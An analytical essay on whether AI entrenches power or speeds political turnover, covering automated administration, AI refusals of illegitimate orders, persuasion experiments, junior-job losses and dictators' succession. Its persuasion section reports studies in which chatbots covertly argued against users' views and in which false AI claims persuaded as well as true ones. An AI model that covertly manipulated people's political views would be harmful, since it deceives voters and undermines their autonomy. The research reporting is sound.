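An automated administration outlasts the government that installs it. Andrew Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* examines the consequences with a formal model in three stages. First, laws and institutions set the safeguards, such as independent review and quick remedies. Then a government under pressure to cut costs decides how much of its work to send through AI and how far to standardise the checks on the results. Finally, a successor takes over the arrangement and may use it well or badly.

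Standardised checks are necessary because AI output is uncertain and officials must be able to defend it. They make open lawbreaking easier to detect, but they also leave behind stable criteria for what passes review, which a successor with bad intentions can learn. In the model, safeguards reduce the extra danger, which grows with the amount of automated work multiplied by the degree of standardisation, so doubling both quadruples it.

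It also follows that standardisation lowers the total risk at first, because it deters blatant abuse, but can raise it past a certain point. A temporary rush to automate can also have lasting effects. A later, well-meaning government will want to repair the system, but it may stop before the danger has passed because rebuilding procedures that already deliver services is expensive.

Human officials make misuse harder, but unevenly. Some comply, while others refuse, leak or quarrel with other offices, so a ruler who wants to misuse an agency depends on particular people. Automated procedures reduce that dependence. Peterson expects this effect to be weaker where AI only advises or where an independent body does the reviewing.

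The model is a mathematical argument that has not been tested against data. Its warning about standardisation depends on better records and more predictable checks arriving together. When Peterson separates the two, better records always lower the risk. If the assumption is roughly right, though, automation means that a new ruler no longer has to win over the previous ruler's officials or wait for them to leave, while a reformer inherits systems that do not retire as officials do.

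### Why some of the delay might survive

AI systems may refuse orders. Forethought doesn't expect them to be blindly loyal by default, because it thinks developers, courts and the public will press for systems that obey the law. It recommends that companies include this requirement in the rules they train models to follow. Anthropic has done something close to this in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks them to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, on the grounds that such attempts have always needed many people's cooperation. However, Anthropic can rewrite the document, and training does not guarantee that the models will obey it.

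If a refusal of this kind were reliable, it would restrain a ruler better than human conscience does. Nixon needed only one official willing to carry out his order, and he found him third in line. If every copy of a model refuses, the ruler has nobody else to ask, unless he or she can change the model or buy another. A staff of identical copies therefore makes the outcome more extreme in either direction, since they all refuse or all comply.

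The US government has been wary of letting suppliers decide what their systems will refuse. The first GSA draft would have given the government a licence for any lawful purpose and barred refusals based on a supplier's own policies. According to Crowell & Moring, the June version dropped the broad licence and limited use to the purposes in each contract. Even a model that follows only lawful orders has to judge which orders are lawful, and that is hardest in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree.

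A system that consistently follows written rules would also speed up lawful changes but not unlawful ones. It would apply the minister's stricter benefit guidance at once, without the caseworkers' quiet resistance, but it would not ignore the statute because she had hinted that it should. For people who think elected governments should get their way within the law, that is an improvement on the present civil service. But claimants, journalists and legislators would have less time to find out whether the guidance was a mistake before it took full effect.

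In other respects, AI might slow change. A model trained on thirty years of benefit decisions may keep reproducing their assumptions in cases that new guidance doesn't clearly cover. Software can also outlast generations of staff. The US tax agency still keeps taxpayers' records in a system whose oldest parts date from the 1960s, and successive administrations have failed to replace it. Language models are easier to redirect than older software because they accept instructions in ordinary words, but the databases, forms and checks around them are no easier to change.

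Laws that require a human decision-maker preserve some delay if that person has the time, knowledge and job security to disagree. An official with two minutes per file has no time to question a draft, and one who never learned the work in a junior post may not notice what is wrong with it. Legislators could require agencies to limit how many drafts an official signs in a day, or to publish how often officials overrule the AI system. Either rule would reduce the savings that made the system attractive.

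Competition among suppliers also helps. If three companies' models each handled a third of a ministry's cases, one company's update would change only a third of the decisions, and a comparison with the other two might reveal the change. The protection is weaker if the models learned from similar data, or if all three suppliers want the same contract. Early in 2026 the US government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company resisted a Pentagon demand to allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The dispute is evidence that suppliers differ in what they will permit. It also suggests that a government that objects to one supplier's limits can turn to another, and that those limits will delay it less if its agencies can easily switch models.

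## Whether AI can shift voters' views faster than cohorts replace each other

The companies whose systems advise ministries also run chatbots for the public, so AI could influence voters as well as officials. It might change current voters' minds, perhaps within weeks. Or it might shape people's views in their formative years. Those views might last for life, but they would take much longer to affect elections because new voters replace only about 1.5 percent of the electorate each year.

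### Arguing with people who already vote

AI systems now change people's minds more effectively than skilled humans do in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

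The researchers gave the best human persuaders time to prepare and prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
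| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

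AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

But these people had agreed to take part in a study and had a persuader's full attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot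 and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. The gap probably exists because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anybody into an argument.

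Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, accounted for the cost of reaching people. According to Simon, they estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaign methods. At those prices, the $100 million that AI investors have put into Leading the Future would be enough to persuade between 1.3 and 2.1 million people, or about 1 percent of the Americans who voted in 2024, compared with 1 million people using ordinary methods. The saving is useful to a campaign, but it does not greatly change what money can do in an election.

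AI owners have one advantage over campaigns, because people come to their chatbots without being paid or pursued. In the eight-week experiment, which is the best available test of that advantage, controlling the chatbot did little to shift users' views while users chose the subject. However, the experiment covered only one economic policy. A chatbot that raised political subjects itself might shift views more, but users would be more likely to notice.

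In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not shown up in the real world, even though every campaign can buy it. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages shortly before the 2026 US midterms. The lack of visible effects is reasonable evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points and would miss a 1-point shift.

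### Fading effects and the pace of replacement

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 rated the policy positions again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months. Similarly, Kiley and Vaisey found that most apparent changes in adults' views in the General Social Survey did not last.

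The table compares these results with cohort replacement. The last two rows assume that a seventh of the 21-point effect lasts for ten months, roughly the share that lasted in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

| Source of change | Shift in overall support, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten years of cohort replacement, 10-point gap between new and departing voters | 1.5 |
| Ten years of cohort replacement at the 2002–2018 rate for same-sex relationships | 5 |
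| Eight weeks of covert argument with every voter | 1 |
| One open conversation with every voter, immediately afterwards | 21 |
| The same conversation, ten months later | 3 |
| The same conversation with one voter in ten, ten months later | 0.3 |

Immediately after an open conversation, the shift is as large as about forty years of cohort replacement at the fastest rate in the table. Ten months later, it equals about six years of replacement if every voter takes part, or about seven months if one in ten does. Even these figures overstate what a campaign pushing everyone in one direction would achieve, because the covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, while many voters would already agree with the campaign.

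Even so, the 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues call a little effect equals about two years of cohort replacement at the fastest rate in the table. Weak persuasion can therefore shift views faster than cohort replacement does, provided the effect lasts or the persuasion continues. Nobody knows whether covert arguments would keep adding a point every eight weeks. Open conversations might not add up to much if they were far apart. If people had one every ten months, and a seventh of each effect survived until the next, the lasting shift would level off at about 3.5 points.

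A campaign also doesn't need to change minds permanently. It could persuade people in the last week before an election or referendum, and the result would stand even after their opinions drifted back. If the winners then exempted AI developers from liability, opponents would face the same slow turnover in the Senate and the courts as with any other law.

### When both sides have persuasive AI

Opposing campaigns would cancel part of each other's effect. In a *Nature* study before the 2024 US election, more than 2,000 people spent about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in the two previous elections, according to the think tank AEI. The pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters more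 than 2 points towards him, Smithsonian Magazine reports. If equal numbers from each camp talked to the other side's bot, the average preference would move by less than one point.

The two sides' AI persuasion would not fully cancel out if one side had a better model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

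Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could gain influence even if both sides had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Competition between companies would limit this on most subjects, but it might not on a bill that made all AI developers liable for serious harm, since they would all have a reason to oppose it. That is conjecture, and the experiments concern ordinary policies and candidates. Their results may not carry over to arguments about the companies themselves, because people might be more suspicious of a chatbot that defended its maker.

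*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on 60 British policy issues, found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, found that AI shifted opinions even without explicit instructions to persuade, so a disclosure rule that covered only deliberate persuasion would miss this kind of influence.

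### What people learn when young

The psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin published the best-known test of the idea of formative years in 1989. They used American election surveys that had interviewed the same people several times between the 1950s and 1980. If political views settle early, people in their late teens and early twenties should change their views most, and everyone older much less. If people grow more rigid throughout life, their views should keep getting more stable with age.

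Krosnick and Alwin found the first pattern, in which political attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults, then became stable and stayed so. The oldest people gave less consistent answers than the middle-aged, but the researchers traced this to random error, not to real changes of mind.

Later research supports the idea that youth is formative more clearly than the idea that views are fixed in old age. In 1998 Penny Visser and Krosnick found that people were easier to persuade in early and late adulthood than in between. Yair Ghitza, Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach modelled decades of American presidential voting and estimated that political events at age 18 affect a person's later party preference about three times as much as events at 40. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions they used to separate the effects of age, period and cohort.

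The Vietnam draft provides better evidence that an experience in youth can cause a lasting change. In December 1969 the US government drew birth dates at random to decide the order in which to draft young men. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker studied men from the high-school class of 1965, comparing those whose low numbers made them likely to be drafted with those whose high numbers made them safe. The men with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic. Traces of the difference remained in interviews in the 1990s.

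That result concerns an event that could have killed these men. Asking a chatbot for advice is a much weaker experience, though a person may do it thousands of times.

### Growing up with chatbots

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that more than a third of young people surveyed in 11 countries by the youth organisation Young Life had an AI companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in the software than in some of their friends or relatives.

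A 2026 Pew survey found that 20 percent of American adults under 30 turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, twice the share among all American adults (O'Sullivan 2026, *AI as a secret confidant*).

The Gallup results suggest caution. Only 20 percent of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the previous month, though in Brazil almost 40 percent used it daily. About 93 percent of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI was seldom their only source of advice. The figures also cover advice of every kind, most of which may have nothing to do with politics. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show whether loneliness led them to AI or resulted from it.

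No study has yet followed a cohort that grew up with chatbots through its adult voting life, because someone who was 15 when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is only about 19 now. The claim that AI advice in youth shapes political views for life is therefore an inference from separate findings that young people's views are more open to influence and that many of them use AI.

Suppose the inference is right, and that from now on AI moves the views of every new voter by 21 points, permanently. After ten years these voters would make up about 15 percent of the electorate, and overall support would have moved by

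0.15 × 21 = 3.2 points

After thirty years the shift would be about 9.5 points. That is large by political standards, but almost none of it would happen in the few years when AI forecasters expect the largest changes. An AI owner who wanted to win votes before 2030 would do better to try to persuade people who can already vote.

### When AI repeats people's views back to them

AI might instead slow changes in opinion. Developers train chatbots on what people write and on which answers users like. If a chatbot repeats people's existing beliefs back to them, they may grow more confident in those beliefs, and the next model will learn from what they then write.

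*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, a group of people estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone makes a noisy measurement and hears the AI system's estimate, which combines the whole group's beliefs. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI system then combines their updated beliefs into a more confident estimate, which they hear in the next round.

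The outcome depends on a single number:

number of people × *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the weight the AI system gives to each person's belief, and *b* is the weight each person gives to the AI system's. The product of *a*, *b* and the number of people measures how much confidence grows each time beliefs pass from the people to the AI system and back. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the right answer. If it is more than 1, the repeated confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount in each round. The new measurements then count for less and less, and the group settles on a wrong answer. For a group of 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

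Real people are harder to trap than this because they talk to one another, check facts and may give less weight to a source that sums up the views of millions of strangers. Many political disagreements are also about values, so there is no correct quantity to measure.

The model has no births or deaths, and adding them probably wouldn't change the result. Newcomers would bring fresh measurements, much as Mannheim's newcomers bring fresh contact, but the AI system would keep the confidence it had built up from earlier members and pass it on. Newcomers who trusted the system as much as those members did would soon agree with them. Cohort replacement breaks the loop only if new cohorts trust AI less or developers train it differently.

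The researchers also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority drew its views from the group but appeared to be an expert. The simulated people started with differing opinions on four subjects from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They converged near one extreme on all four. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. It is weak evidence of how strongly the loop affects humans, because the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence.

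Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. Variety turned downwards when each of three new model versions arrived. For the heaviest users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

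Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Their measurements also do not directly test the hypothesis, because people who raise fewer moral subjects with a chatbot may still disagree about those subjects as much as before.

Experiments on persuasion give mixed support to the idea that AI hardens existing views. In the *Nature* study, a bot that agreed with a voter's choice of candidate strengthened that preference. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment that instructed AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that they made people more confident. The studies measured different things, since a voter can prefer a candidate more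 strongly without becoming surer of any belief. Together they cast doubt on whether agreeable chatbots alone would stop public opinion from changing.

An earlier project, ProgressGym (2024), also led by Tianyi Qiu, tried to prepare AI systems for changes in human values. The researchers trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, so that each model roughly represented the values of its time. They then set three tasks for AI training methods: keeping up with values as they change, predicting the next change, and managing the loop in which people and AI influence each other.

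Keeping up is the least controversial of these, because it leaves the change to people. Prediction is riskier because trends can stop. American attitudes to the roles of men and women moved steadily towards equality for twenty years and then stalled in the mid-1990s, so a system that extended the trend would have run ahead of the public. Whoever trained the system, in practice an AI owner, would also choose which changes count as progress.

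### What young people think of AI, and whether they will keep thinking it

If young people view AI more favourably than their elders and keep that view as they age, cohort replacement will gradually help AI owners. In 2023 Pew Research Center found that 61 percent of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 42 percent of those under 30. If people kept these views for life, cohort replacement would reduce concern by about 3 points a decade.

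In Pew's surveys, the share of all American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. The 14-point rise in one year was nearly fifty times the change that cohort replacement could have produced, and in the opposite direction.

Young people use AI more than older people do, but many have negative views of it. In Pew's 2025 survey, about six in ten adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of those 65 and over. In the Harvard Youth Poll that autumn, 59 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Among Americans aged 14 to 29 in Gallup's 2026 survey, the share who felt excited about AI had fallen from 36 to 22 percent in a year, while the share who felt angry had risen from 22 to 31 percent.

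These polls measure attitudes toward AI, and a person can like a chatbot while wanting the state to restrain the company that runs it. The respondents are also at the age when views are most open to influence, so this year's anger may fade as last year's excitement did. The draft lottery findings suggest that the anger would be more likely to last if AI took away something these people could not easily get back, such as the start of a career.

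## Whether newcomers can still rise when AI does the junior work

Political careers often start in low-profile junior jobs. Legislative aides answer constituents' letters and summarise bills, law clerks research cases and draft opinions for judges, and party workers write briefings and organise volunteers. AI systems can now do much of this research and writing. Deaths and retirements will keep opening senior posts, but institutions that stop training juniors will have fewer candidates to fill them.

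### How junior posts produce leaders

Between a sixth and a fifth of members of recent US Congresses had worked as congressional staff. Six of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court at the start of 2026 had clerked there. In Britain, the share of MPs from the main parties who had previously worked in politics rose from about 3 percent in 1979 to 17 percent in 2015, according to the House of Commons Library. Four of the eight presidents of France's Fifth Republic attended the École nationale d'administration, a state school for trainee senior officials. Xi Jinping's first job after university was as secretary to Geng Biao, who later became China's defence minister.

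These junior jobs both train people and select them. When a clerk drafts an opinion and the judge rewrites half of it, the clerk learns which arguments hold up, and the judge learns whether the clerk has good judgement and may later recommend her for a better post. If the judge keeps the clerk but lets an AI system write the first draft, the clerk still makes contacts, but she gets less practice and the judge has less of her work to assess.

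Newcomers could still enter politics without junior posts. At least four-fifths of members of Congress had never worked on its staff before they were elected, and many of them came from law, business or local office. Courts and civil services depend more on people who trained inside them. Senior people also choose their own juniors, and probably favour those who think as they do. Without junior posts, legislatures might recruit more people from outside politics, or more people rich or famous enough to skip the early steps.

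### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on entry-level work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month in the United States. The paper ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others.

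Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes better for knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than for knowledge gained through practice. If so, junior political jobs are vulnerable, because a new aide knows how a bill becomes law but has not yet learned, as her boss has, which committee chair will block it and why.

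The evidence that AI caused the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and removes about two-thirds of it in a sample that starts later. Education may be a rival explanation, but it may also be part of how AI causes the decline, since formal education teaches the kind of knowledge that AI reproduces well. The most exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. They have since lost about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but roughly 13 of those points reversed the earlier boom.

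AI probably explains part of the gap, though nobody has measured how much. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, called the AI explanation flawed and pointed to rising interest rates as an alternative. But the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after rates had peaked, and accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the estimate.

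French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring for office jobs fell 28 percent.

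Contract terminations in France have declined too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. If fewer people enter and fewer leave, a firm keeps about as many staff while its posts change hands less often, so AI could slow turnover without eliminating any jobs.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a generally weak market for young workers may account for much of the decline. This is a good reason not to attribute every lost trainee post to AI, but it does not rule out an effect in the most exposed jobs.

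### Junior posts in government

None of these studies isolates AI's effect on junior government posts, and no other published study seems to do so. The American payroll data are a particularly poor guide to ministries. In their summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their results differ from national surveys mainly in education, health care and public administration.

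The US civil service was short of young people long before chatbots. Before the cuts of 2025, fewer than one in ten federal employees was under 30, compared with about one in five workers nationwide. The Trump administration then dismissed recent hires and, in February 2025, ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with advanced degrees into government since the 1970s. A fall in the number of young officials since then is therefore poor evidence of AI's effect. A better test would compare offices that adopted AI at different times but had the same hiring rules.

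Some public bodies also have less reason than firms to cut junior posts. A firm that replaces a trainee with software keeps the savings. A member of the US House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staff from a public allowance but cannot keep what is left over, and a Supreme Court justice who hires three clerks instead of four gains nothing. Ministries are more like firms, because finance departments press them to reduce staff. Junior posts will therefore probably last longer in legislatures and courts than in ministries, though junior staff may learn less from them than they used to.

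The damage from cutting trainees would take years to appear. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that managers might see AI produce convincing work, conclude that it has replaced the underlying skill, and hire fewer people. The organisation would then slowly run out of experienced staff who understand its systems, because it no longer trains their successors. Rohde argues mainly from software development and offers no new measurements. Some of his evidence concerns weaknesses of 2025 coding systems that newer ones have partly overcome.

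In government, though, his point about successors holds even if AI does the work perfectly. A software company might manage without human experts, but laws generally require a judge or minister to be a person. Suppose a ministry takes on 100 trainees a year, loses 6 percent of each intake every year, and needs ten new senior officials from each intake after 15 years. The number of candidates left by then is

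100 × 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 40

The ministry can promote one in four of the trainees who remain. If it halves its intake, only 20 will remain and it will have to promote one in two, which makes it much less selective. If it made the cut in 2027, its choice of senior officials would not narrow until 2042, and restoring the intake then would take another 15 years to widen it again. Cutting the intake would therefore have little effect on who holds senior posts during a rapid shift of power to AI owners. It would matter more to a later government that wanted to take work back from AI systems and needed experienced people to do it.

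### The argument that society would stop changing

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI could close nearly every route by which outsiders displace people in power. It assumes "labor-replacing AI", meaning systems that do the vast majority of paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human work has almost no market value.

Talent is hard to buy at present because rich people often cannot tell who is good at a job outside their own field, the best people are few, and many of them care more about their own projects than about pay. A newcomer with a rare skill can therefore beat an opponent with far more money. But companies can copy an AI system, sell its work cheaply and train it to pursue whatever the buyer wants. Rich people can then buy results directly, and people who have only their labour to offer lose their main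 source of power.

Drago and Laine apply this to several careers. Investors could fund hundreds of new companies run by AI instead of looking for founders. AI might soon end human achievement in the hard sciences, where answers are easy to check. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek became influential partly because original worldviews are rare, and if AI produces many of them, any human successor might go unnoticed. Armies of machines would mostly benefit countries that are already powerful.

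They don't expect politics to redistribute wealth. They rely on Walter Scheidel's history *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Without such an upheaval, those who owned capital when AI replaced labour would have a permanent advantage. In the future they imagine, someone who asks why a person is powerful is told, "oh, my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI".

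In a society where AI replaces nearly all labour, generational turnover would continue but change very little, because the newcomers would mostly be the heirs of those who had done well before. Mannheim's "fresh contact" requires newcomers who see society differently and can act on that view. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that AI replaces nearly all labour, and the payroll data so far show nothing close to that.

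### Where outsiders might still get in

New technologies have often weakened established elites by making something else scarce. Landowners lost power to industrialists once factories produced more wealth than farmland. If AI makes mental work cheap, electricity, sites for data centres or the public's trust may become more valuable, and the people who control them could rise. But existing owners can buy power stations and land, so this reply to Drago and Laine is strongest for things that money cannot easily buy, such as trust and votes.

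Rich incumbents also lose to smaller rivals today. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google had far more money and computing power than OpenAI, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google released a chatbot of its own. This also supports part of Drago and Laine's argument, because all eight inventors of the transformer eventually left Google. Talented people can leave a company and take their ideas elsewhere, which its AI systems cannot do.

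For now, AI may help challengers more than incumbents. Drago and Laine accept that AI has made starting a company easier and may make campaigning cheaper. Members of Congress already have publicly paid staff to research issues and draft speeches. A challenger with three volunteers can get some of the same help from a chatbot subscription. But she still lacks the incumbent's name recognition, and AI would no longer help her more than the incumbent if expensive models persuaded voters much better than cheap ones.

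Elections also let people rise without an employer, even if their labour is worth little to companies. In 2018 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had recently worked as a bartender, beat Joe Crowley, one of the most senior Democrats in the House, in a primary, though he spent more than ten times as much as she did. Drago and Laine think politics may be among the careers AI affects least, because most people want a human in the job and politicians make the rules. They also say people without jobs might have time to build a new political movement.

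Elections do less to replace the training that junior posts provide. Even Ocasio-Cortez had interned in Senator Edward Kennedy's office as a student. Radcliffe and Marriner's figures on earlier waves of newcomers suggest that members without experience of elected office often don't last long in Congress. A newcomer who has never worked in government may also rely more on advice, and if few experienced aides are left, that advice will probably come from an AI system. Elections are therefore the best counterexample to a completely static society, but while they guarantee newcomers a chance at a seat, they are much less certain to give them the ability to use it.

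### What happens to a field when its leader dies

Even without AI, powerful people can hold newcomers back just by staying in their positions. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin measured this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They then used a database that groups papers by subject to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked.

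Publication in a subfield might rise or fall for many reasons besides a death. The researchers therefore matched these subfields with 31,142 others whose leading scientists were still alive, choosing leaders of similar age with similarly cited papers. They compared how output changed in the two groups after the death. Output had followed similar paths in both groups before the death, which makes it more likely that the death caused the later difference. The table gives the change relative to the matched subfields.

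| Papers published after the leader's death | Change |
|---|---|
| All papers | +5%, statistically uncertain |
| By the leader's former collaborators | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, among the 1% most cited | +38% |
| By everyone else, where the leader was among the more cited half | +13% |
| By everyone else, where the leader was among the less cited half | +4%, statistically uncertain |

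Five years after the deaths, the increase in papers by non-collaborators had fully offset the decline in papers by collaborators. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere. They did not publish more in total, because their new papers replaced work they would have done in other areas.

Few of the dead scientists had formal power to keep rivals out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health, and three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent person. A leader's allies could also protect a subfield after the leader's death. Where more of the leader's collaborators had sat on grant panels, outsiders' output did not measurably rise, though this comparison cannot establish cause.

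The study is good causal evidence that established leaders hold outsiders back, and politics works similarly in some respects. Ambitious politicians often wait for a seat to become vacant instead of challenging a popular incumbent, and a departing leader's allies may still control money and nominations. But only one person can hold a seat, while any number of scientists can enter a subfield at once. Political leaders, unlike leading scientists, can also be voted out while alive. The study's percentages therefore cannot be used to predict how much a legislature would change after a party leader's death.

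Azoulay and colleagues also warn that insiders may be more likely to take over in fields that need expensive equipment, because somebody has to decide who may use it. Their data give this little support so far. Subfields that rely on large clinical trials showed effects of similar size, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. The warning matters for AI because the most ambitious research needs computing power that a few companies control. A newcomer with a better idea may need those companies' permission to test it.

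Most of the scientists who entered a subfield after its leader died were outsiders, but not necessarily young. Only about 1 percent of the papers in these subfields came from first-time authors. The study therefore supports the claim that a leader's departure lets in new ideas, but not that it lets in a new generation. The outsiders had usually trained as juniors in other people's laboratories. If AI took over junior work in many professions at once, fewer experienced outsiders would be ready to move in when a leader left.

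## What happens when rulers and owners die, and whether AI could remove that limit

A dictator's death usually leaves the dictatorship in place. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) concludes that most leadership changes create an opening for a new regime, but that a death in office seldom does. If this is right, death limits entrenched power less than it seems to, and much depends on what happens at succession, the passing of a ruler's or owner's power to someone else at death or departure.

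### What follows a dictator's death

*What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016) is a summary by two political scientists of their research on all 79 autocratic rulers who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They counted a regime as intact if the same group still held power under the same basic rules.

| | After a death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
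| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup during the year | 6% | 32% |
| Where the regime fell, a new dictatorship followed | 70% | 54% |
| Where the regime fell, democracy followed | 30% | 46% |

Another version of the work gives 92 percent instead of 87. The two figures may use different definitions, since a regime can survive the handover itself and still collapse within the year.

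The comparison makes death look more harmless than it is. The other ways rulers leave office include coups, civil wars and foreign interventions, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a Michigan State University release. People often start these to bring down the regime. Rulers who die in office are also more secure. They had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways.

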